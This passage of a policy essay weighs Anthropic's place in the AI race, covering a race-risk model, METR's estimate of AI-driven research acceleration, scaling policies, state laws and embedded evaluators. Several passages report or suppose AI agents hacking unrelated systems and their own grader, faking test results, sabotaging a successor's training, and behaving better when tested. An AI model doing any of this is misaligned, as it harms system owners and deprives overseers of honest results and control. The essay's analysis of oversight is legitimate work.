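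Joining the discussions is easier than getting results from them. The accord is a one-page promise of self-regulation. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, treated it as if it had achieved its goal. Raemon thinks Anthropic wants its place at the frontier to give it "a seat at the table". He complains that it urges the West to race when it should be preparing people for a pause that might last more than a decade.

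The company could also still set an **example**. Amodei calls this kind of control the race to the top, and his November essay explains how he thinks it works. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. Responsible practices also attract talented people whom competitors want. When a recruit joins because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds in a footnote that this still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully.

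That is plausible, because recruits can turn down the leader for the company in second place. Karnofsky's argument that companies find it much easier to copy something that already works doesn't depend on rank either. CA23 accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. However, companies are more likely to copy practices that benefit them. A rival may gain staff and customers by copying a popular security measure, but it would fall behind every company that kept training if it copied a decision to stop. Setting an example is therefore least likely to work where the stakes are highest, unless a government makes everyone follow it.

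The company would have no **lead to spend** on a pause. If it stopped, the leader would carry on, and the company would only lose its place. Karnofsky defended this kind of control in 2023, arguing that a lead of several months could allow AI systems to do huge amounts of alignment research and, if that research failed, could allow convincing demonstrations of danger. Hassabis's old idea of a pause near the end also depends on having such a lead. CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month. In 2025 the researcher who had replied to Raemon about a one-year pause gave a median guess of minus three months, which would put Anthropic three months behind.

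Rivals can also share a lead. If the top two companies slow down together, they can use whatever lead they have over the third, and a law can slow every company it covers. Amodei now proposes roughly this. He wants legislation that requires risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators embedded in the companies. It would also regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do all the research that produces better ones. He also wants coordination with China, and export controls that keep the democracies ahead. A second-placed company could campaign for all of this, but it would be seeking time through its voice rather than using a lead of its own.

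**Dominance** requires a lead. It was part of Yudkowsky's original plan, and some people still think the world needs something like it. Raemon argues that someone will eventually build a reckless AI unless everyone is stopped from doing so, either by a "pivotal act" or by a slower process, preferably one that many countries agree on. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee speaking only for himself, suggested to Raemon that moderately powerful AI might help carry out such an act before anyone needs to align something far stronger. CA23 believes the company will race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use up its lead on alignment research, and then gamble on a pivotal act.

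Anthropic has not announced any such plan. The nearest thing in Amodei's writing is his suggestion, in a passage on export controls that Raemon quotes, that a temporary lead might be "parlayed into a durable advantage". But he was referring to a lead held by the United States and its allies. That may not much comfort a reader who fears concentrated power, but dominance by a group of countries needs different defences from dominance by one company.

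### "You can't do safety from second place"

A short remark attributed to Anthropic, "you can't do safety from second place", has made the company's position harder to determine. It became widely known through a list of nine complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. The eighth complaint, as given in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that Anthropic made this comment after the White House accord. The entry doesn't include the speaker's name or the surrounding remarks. Calvin made his criticism on 19 October, and Amodei replied publicly two days later (Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*). According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this and two other items better, which suggests that someone at the company did say something close to it.

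A month later Amodei denied that the race to the top was about "rushing to build safe AI" before other companies could build the unsafe kind. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier remark, if the remark is meant literally. A company in second place can do safety research, lobby and set an example, as Amodei acknowledges in a footnote. But it can't use a lead or dominate without getting ahead of everyone else. So the earlier remark is true only of the kinds of control that Amodei says the race to the top is not about.

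Perhaps the speaker was just compressing Amodei's view. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. But a close second is also at the frontier. The slogan made being first a requirement, when Amodei had said only that the strategy works much better near the front, and the difference matters a great deal to a company deciding how fast to go.

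Raemon's reconstruction fits the slogan better than it fits the essay. He wrote it in 2025 as an outsider's guess, and he believes the company's leaders are trying to do good as they see it. On his account, Anthropic means to stay at the frontier so that it has a say in policy, and to race to roughly human-level AI that can help align stronger systems. It then means to help secure a lead over China, perhaps slow down briefly, and build superintelligence. He fills in the step after that with only question marks. The essay has since added detailed proposals for slowing down. But his version shows how easy it is to confuse the kinds of control. The company first needs to be at the frontier to influence policy, then needs a lead to do its research, and it is hard to say how much dominance the plan assumes.

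In November 2026 Anthropic's critics and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, were largely arguing about different things. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, joined a public statement saying that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center accused the company of trying to consolidate power. The first charge is about seeking a lead, and the second is about seeking dominance. Amodei was defending Anthropic as a company that leads others to imitate it. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can set a good example while trying to beat its competitors.

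Calvin's list also includes an in-house chip team, $500 billion in deals for compute, and heavy use of that compute to speed up Anthropic's own AI research. Amodei calls these ordinary business that predates his call for pacing. Because Anthropic's rivals are spending heavily too, these investments would make sense whether it wanted to dominate or only to stay close enough to be copied.

What a company does when it is ahead is better evidence. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June while it strengthened their safeguards against hacking. He thinks this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company that cared only about winning would have had little reason to make that sacrifice. But Anthropic held back a product, and Amodei did not say that it had slowed research on the next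 one. To spend a lead in Karnofsky's sense, Anthropic would have to use that time to work on safety instead of more capable models.

The objection that control is an illusion because the technology spreads also depends on which kind of control is meant. If rivals can match a model within weeks, its maker has almost no lead to use and very little hope of dominance. But officials can still listen to the maker, and rivals that catch up can also adopt its safeguards if they have a reason to.

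## Would it be built anyway, and does joining speed it up?

The claim that someone will build powerful AI anyway is easy to accept in a weak form. Many companies and governments want what such a system could do, so it would be surprising if nobody built one within a century. An essay in The Guardian gives the usual reason, which is that AGI is too useful not to build.

A company that joins the race on these grounds needs the stronger claim that the technology would arrive at about the same time and in much the same way without it. Suppose its entry brings superintelligence forward from 2050 to 2030. Someone would still have built it eventually, but people now have twenty fewer years to work on alignment, pass laws or decide against building it. In his 2015 email to Musk, Altman went straight from claiming that nobody could stop AI to asking who should build it first, without considering whether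 a second laboratory would change the date.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, objects to framing the question this way. It argues that stories about AGI make the technology seem to advance on its own, so its present course looks inevitable. People can grant that AI is useful and still ask how many companies should build it, and how fast.

### Objections to the premise

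Landau-Taylor thinks the people who warned about AI brought about what they feared. On his account, OpenAI's founders took their belief in the power of machine intelligence from Yudkowsky, and a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, finally prompted them to start the company. Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety there and co-founded OpenAI months later. In 2013, Landau-Taylor had asked two leading figures in Yudkowsky's circle, one of them the head of MIRI, whether a campaign of warnings might inspire people to build the AI it warned about. Both knew the argument and agreed that this could well happen, but neither told him why the benefits of the campaign would outweigh that risk.

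This history doesn't establish how much later AI would have come without the warnings. Hoffman's readers pointed out in 2017 that Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had large research groups before OpenAI existed. Even if the warnings did start the race, nobody can withdraw them, and in 2026 several rich companies will carry on whether or not any one person joins them. The argument that AI would be built anyway is therefore a good one for a newcomer today, but it is weaker for the founders of OpenAI, because if a few essays and one conference could change who built AI and when, its course was less fixed than they supposed.

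The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, attacks the version of the premise in which China would build it anyway. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he criticises what Amodei calls the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies scales up AI quickly, uses it to achieve military superiority, and offers a share of the benefits to countries that support the coalition. Tegmark argues that if the West does this, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a suicide race because people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

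Tegmark would let companies build any AI tool that meets national safety standards. They would have to hold back AGI until they could give numerical guarantees like those regulators require for jet engines and nuclear reactors. He thinks each government would adopt such standards out of self-interest, before any treaty.

One reader replied to Tegmark that the winning move is an agreement, not simply declining to play, and that treaties on nuclear weapons and the climate have gone badly. Another thought the real disagreement was about which disaster to fear more. This reader suspected that Amodei, who has put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 5% and 25%, puts the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50% to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it. Anthropic does argue that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules that govern it.

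The strength of Tegmark's argument depends on how likely the first AGI is to escape control. If escape is nearly certain, it hardly matters who builds it, but if its makers will probably keep control, a government that fears its rival will win has a reason to race. Both governments would also have to share Tegmark's estimate before either stopped out of self-interest, and at present neither seems to.

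In *Obsolete*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argues against both the belief that the project of building frontier AI won't work and the belief that nobody can stop it. On this view, the race isn't inevitable, because companies are building frontier AI for the money they get from customers and investors. Governments can change what is profitable, for example by making developers liable for the harm their models do.

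But profit also makes "someone will" true. If one company withdraws, its customers and chips go to another. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that profits, competition at home and abroad, and resistance from President Trump stand in the way. These obstacles are serious, and governments control most of them. So Lovely's point is a better argument for legislation than for one company staying out.

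Soares's condition is that anyone who builds AI on the excuse that others would build it anyway must do everything possible to change those circumstances. That would mean campaigning for a halt and promising to stop if everyone else did. Amodei can answer that he never claimed to have no choice, since he also wants AI for its benefits. He would then owe the public a campaign for careful development instead, and he is running one. This answer is consistent, but it gives up the excuse, because a builder who would carry on even if everyone else were willing to stop can't also claim that everyone else forces them to build.

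### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The race can be very dangerous even though every team wants to avoid a disaster.

There are n teams. Chance gives each one a capability c, anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The payoffs to a team are:

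- 1 if its own AI succeeds
- 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds
- 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth se to the team, because the AI succeeds with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. Its expected gain is therefore εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n.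 The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ is larger than en, teams choose full safety. More teams and more enmity both lower s. A larger μ raises it, because a team gains less from lowering its safety when ability matters more to who wins.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If every team's capability is known to all, the leader only has to consider the runner-up. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, at which the runner-up would gain nothing by taking more risk. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader who is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster.

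For e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Halving the enmity between teams cuts the five-team figures sharply, to 20%, 44% and 45%. Adding teams nearly always raises the risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking, because a weak, reckless team is then unlikely to beat a large field. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

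In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" placed the real world close to the first row of the table, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Today's companies are much nearer the last row. Testers rank each new AI system within days of its release, although unreleased systems stay hidden. Leads are small, and in the paper's model the leading team takes the most risk when its lead is small. High enmity is also realistic, given that OpenAI's founders feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis.

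Other assumptions in the model fit real AI development badly. The model's race has one finish and one winner, but real companies release one AI system after another, and any of them could cause a disaster. Precautions in the model always slow a team down, while Amodei argues that they also attract staff and customers. All the teams in the model share the same motives and respond to pressure in the same way, so none is inherently more careful than the others. A founder who expects to be different is claiming to resist that pressure, and in this race the team that resists wins less often. The model also leaves out how long development takes, so a new team can make the others less careful but can't make AI arrive sooner.

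### The break-even point

In an example with invented numbers, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company wins the AI race and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful company stays out, a careless one is sure to win, so the risk is 20%. If it enters and has a 40% chance of winning, the average risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%.

The careful company's entry may also make everyone hurry. If hurrying multiplies every risk by 1.25, the average returns to 16% × 1.25 = 20%, and joining has not reduced it. If hurrying multiplies the risks by more than 1.25, joining raises the average.

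The margin is much smaller if the founders overestimate their caution or their chance of winning. If their company's true risk is 18%, because commercial pressure has made it more like its rivals than they realise, entry lowers the average only to 19.2%, and a multiplier of 1.05 is enough to make joining harmful. If they really are twice as careful but have only a 10% chance of winning, the average is 19%, and a multiplier of 1.06 is enough.

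How much risk is added by speeding up AI development depends on what people would have done with the lost time. One of the researchers who argued with Raemon guessed that a well-run, year-long pause might halve the risk, from about 40% to 20%. If losing such a year doubles the risk, a careful company with a 40% chance of winning breaks even on risk when it brings the critical moment forward by just under four months. This estimate is probably too harsh on the company, since an ordinary year of competition does less to reduce risk than a well-run pause.

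Landau-Taylor doubts that delaying AGI has any value. He thinks American institutions are getting less competent, so a delay could mean that AGI arrives when the government is less able to handle it. He may be right about governments, but researchers would keep what they learned about alignment during the delay even if the government got worse.

### How fast Anthropic is now moving

Nobody can observe how AI would have developed since 2021 without Anthropic, so any estimate of how much its entry sped up development remains a guess. The evidence on how fast the company now improves its own models is much better. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, sent staff to work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data on benchmarks,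 computing, headcount and AI use, and took no payment apart from free use of the models.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of a capabilities index built from benchmark scores. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

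METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR confidently rules out a quicker build-up of training compute as the cause. In September, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life".

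In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the overall rate of progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Progress comes from more computing and better algorithms. If computing grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing for their experiments, and AI doesn't supply that computing. If labour and computing matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when everyone works faster.

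Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of around twelve. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, inferred from this that AI had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree with him. The estimates differ widely, but all suggest a large effect.

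The public can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR did publish its view that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that the bottleneck analysis behind that view is missing.

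Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This precaution is sensible, but it also admits that what a careful company learns can speed up careless ones. Withholding such information limits the harm that Anthropic does by taking part, but it also stops outsiders from judging how large that harm is. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing between capabilities and safety, which would have been especially useful, but Anthropic withdrew that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

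Anthropic had also made the acceleration sound smaller in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

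The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended share-sale filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

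None of these figures is the multiplier from the break-even example. METR measured one company's speed, and that company's rivals also use AI in their research, so much of the acceleration would probably have happened without Anthropic. But AI-driven research makes a small head start matter more. If progress is twice as fast as before, a company that brings the frontier forward by six months advances it by what used to be a year of progress, and everyone else has half as long to adapt to that progress.

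### The call to pace the frontier

Two months before METR published, Amodei (2026) had named this acceleration as a reason to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines.

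Amodei's plan has three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have, so that the evaluators could verify promises to slow down. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. The last step is coordination with authoritarian states. ABC News reports that Amodei considers a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the easiest agreement to reach with them. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

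Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk also said that AI development needed to slow down. Their statements make it harder to argue that rivals would never accept any restraint, though it is easy for a company to agree in public.

In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation, two of which deal directly with speed. Such a law would slow a company's competitors along with it, which no company can do on its own. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

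In both essays Amodei accepts that companies and governments can choose the pace of AI, and that one careful company will not slow the others by holding back. He still thinks stopping is infeasible. So he holds the weak form of the premise, that someone will build powerful AI eventually, but has given up the strong form, that nobody can affect when. He also concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, so he can no longer defend Anthropic's place at the front by saying the date was fixed anyway.

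Another of Amodei's defences is that earlier acceleration did little damage. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a company could hurry through the early years without doing much harm, provided that it slowed down near the end.

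This is plausible for alignment research that needs capable models. It is less convincing for laws and treaties, which take years to negotiate and don't depend on having a strong model to study. The hurry has also left the companies with data centres to pay for, shareholders to satisfy and rivals close enough to overtake them.

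## Do a careful leader's practices spread to its rivals?

A careful company that speeds up the whole field has to make up for it somehow, and Anthropic's defenders mostly argue that it does so by making its rivals more careful. People can check whether rivals adopted particular practices after Anthropic did, and whether they had other reasons to do so, but nobody can directly measure how much safer a rival has become.

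### How imitation might work

Publishing a technique is the simplest way to spread it. If that works, rivals should start using a method soon after Anthropic describes it. In May 2024 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to one of its commercial models. These break up a network's internal activity into pieces that people can label. OpenAI published similar work on GPT-4 about two weeks later, but a project of this size takes longer than that, so OpenAI must have started before Anthropic published. Other researchers had described the method before Anthropic did, and the head of Anthropic's team had led similar research at OpenAI. People in this field change employers and read the same papers, so they often reach the same idea at about the same time.

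Rivals are also quickest to copy a safety technique that improves their products. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, described a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, which they hoped would help AI follow human wishes. Every leading company now uses some version of it, because it turned programs that predict text into chatbots people would pay for. The technique therefore helped to start the commercial race.

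Amodei describes competition for staff in more detail than any other mechanism. He recalls asking recruits to tell rival companies about a practice, and says the rivals then grew interested in it. If he is right, a rival should adopt a practice after losing several candidates over it, and companies that hire from the same pool should adopt it before companies that don't. But he doesn't name a practice that spread this way, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. The recruits had also just accepted jobs from him when he asked them to pass on the message. The mechanism is believable because the best researchers can choose where they work, but the only evidence for it so far is his recollection.

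Amodei says that customers sometimes have a similar effect. A bank that has used a well-behaved model can demand the same behavior from its next supplier, and rivals would then compete for business on their safety results. However, a bank would object to software that deletes its files even without Anthropic's example. Customers also pay mainly for safety that benefits them. An agent that fakes a test result costs its user money, but other people bear almost all of the small risk that a model helps someone start a pandemic.

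Legislators can also spread one company's practices by requiring others to adopt them. Evidence of this would be a law that imposes duties resembling the company's existing policy on rivals that had never adopted such a policy. But the same law could result if the company had lobbied for rules that required no change on its part.

### Scaling policies

The best-known example of the race to the top is the responsible scaling policy (RSP). Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023. It defined levels of danger, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and tied safeguards to each. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Other companies adopted similar policies, but governments were also pressing them to do so at the time.

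| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House and seven companies | Agreed voluntary safety commitments |
| 12 September 2023 | White House and eight more companies | Extended the commitments |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Published its scaling policy |
| October 2023 | British government | Published leading companies' safety policies, at its own request, before a summit |
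| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Published its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Published its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Pledged in Seoul to publish such policies |
| February 2025 | Meta and xAI | Published a framework and a draft framework |

The documents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same basic design as Anthropic's. Each company lists dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model passes a threshold. OpenAI at first rated models from low to critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and the ability to act autonomously, and said it would release only models that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. Three companies probably would not have written such similar documents within eight months without influencing one another.

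Anthropic designed its policy with advice from the evaluation group now called METR, which developed the idea and urged other companies to adopt policies of their own. OpenAI and Google may have been following METR as much as Anthropic. Both had also already promised the White House to manage the risks of their models. The July 2023 commitments covered Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the second group, which joined a week before Anthropic published its policy.

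The timing of the later policies suggests that governments influenced them more than Anthropic did. The companies that signed the Seoul pledge promised to publish their policies before a summit in Paris in February 2025, and Meta and xAI did so that month. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before Seoul. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists China's Zhipu AI among the signatories, and it is very unlikely that Zhipu joined because it was losing recruits to Anthropic. The British technology secretary said that companies had committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate.

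If the Seoul pledge would have happened anyway, Anthropic brought OpenAI's policy forward by at most about fourteen months and Google's by nine. That matters less than a permanent change. Suppose a rival runs a 1% risk of catastrophe each year without a policy and 0.8% with one. Bringing the policy forward by a year removes 0.2 percentage points of risk once, while persuading a rival that would never have adopted one removes that much every year. But Anthropic had already shown that a company could publish such a policy and still compete, which may have made the Seoul pledge easier for governments to get. I would guess this was its larger contribution.

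Some safeguards did follow from these policies. Anthropic switched on its stronger protections against biological weapons with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI applied its own high-risk safeguards to ChatGPT Agent in July. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic, but both companies' models were reaching the same level of skill in biology at about that time. In the reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei lists strong biological safeguards among the things that have cost Anthropic commercially, so at least part of a costly practice seems to have spread.

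Promises to stop have done worse. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A careless company's conduct can therefore also lower the standard at a more careful one. Anthropic itself has since dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop. A company can also publish a framework without listening to its staff. Basu describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

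### From company policy to state law

A law can require companies to adopt a leader's practices even if they would not copy them voluntarily. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, made the scaling policy a legal duty. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.

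New York and Illinois followed. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Each law is stricter than the one before it, at least on reporting or auditing.

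Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, arguing that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and several rivals already did. Amodei told Calvin that the company had played "a key role" in SB 53 and other state laws at a time when supporting regulation was politically dangerous. He also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 and that others' objections had limited the bill.

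Critics give more weight to Anthropic's response to stricter bills, which they see as evidence that it supports disclosure but resists rules that might restrict what it does. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to weaken an earlier bill, SB 1047, by removing the state's power to act before a disaster and dropping a proposed new agency. After they changed the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that the fines in New York's bill could hurt smaller companies. Critics replied that the bill covered only the largest developers and accused him of misleading the public.

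Karpf (2026) similarly complains in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei has consistently called for regulation, but only of a kind that gives Anthropic an advantage over other companies, because Anthropic already does the testing and auditing it wants the government to require. Almost any law modelled on one company's practice would favour that company, even if the law were good. A better test of Anthropic's motives is whether it supports rules that would burden it more than its rivals. The speed limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei now proposes might be such a rule, because the company furthest along would reach the limit first. But it would also stop rivals from using recursive self-improvement to overtake the leader.

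SB 53 has a weakness that comes from its origin in voluntary policies. Each company writes its own framework and must then obey it, so an ambitious promise becomes a legal risk. In the list Mowshowitz quotes, Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy, with nothing binding on how it uses models internally. Amodei defends this as necessary flexibility. It may be, but a rival could copy that arrangement as easily as the scaling policy.

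California would probably have passed some transparency law without Anthropic. The legislator behind SB 53 had already tried to pass an earlier bill, SB 1047, and experts advising the governor had recommended more disclosure. Anthropic's support probably helped by undermining the claim that no frontier developer could accept the bill. But the company later circulated a draft federal bill that would override parts of state law, which weakens its claim to lasting credit for these laws.

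### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's newest proposal for the industry is to let outside evaluators work inside each company. Outsiders usually test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might do serious harm inside a company before anyone outside sees it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. The danger also depends on whether the company monitors the model everywhere it is used, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in it because it wants to become an embedded evaluator.

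Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's essay. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In it, Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. In October, METR staff began work with access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

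Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they assess. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment. Accenture's independence is less clear because it earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it may have reasons not to offend a leading supplier even if it holds no shares.

Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose large fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator who sits beside its staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators earn the same as the staff,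 the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who calls METR "not meaningfully independent" and understaffed, and says Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The field's small size makes this worse. METR grew out of an organisation founded by Paul Christiano, Amodei's former colleague at OpenAI, and it now assesses Anthropic partly against a kind of policy it helped design.

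METR's conduct so far partly answers the charge. It kept the right to reveal when Anthropic had removed evidence that mattered to its conclusions, and it used that right at the top of its report on AI-driven research. It also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might already have crossed a warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would have done neither. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can embarrass Anthropic but cannot make the company show it evidence or change anything. Embarrassment may be enough on small matters, because Anthropic's recruits and customers care about its reputation for safety. It would be a weak defence if Anthropic ever had to choose between following METR's advice and leading the field.

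### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, a little over two weeks after Amodei's essay, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of controls. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies and agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

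| Layer | Its job | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
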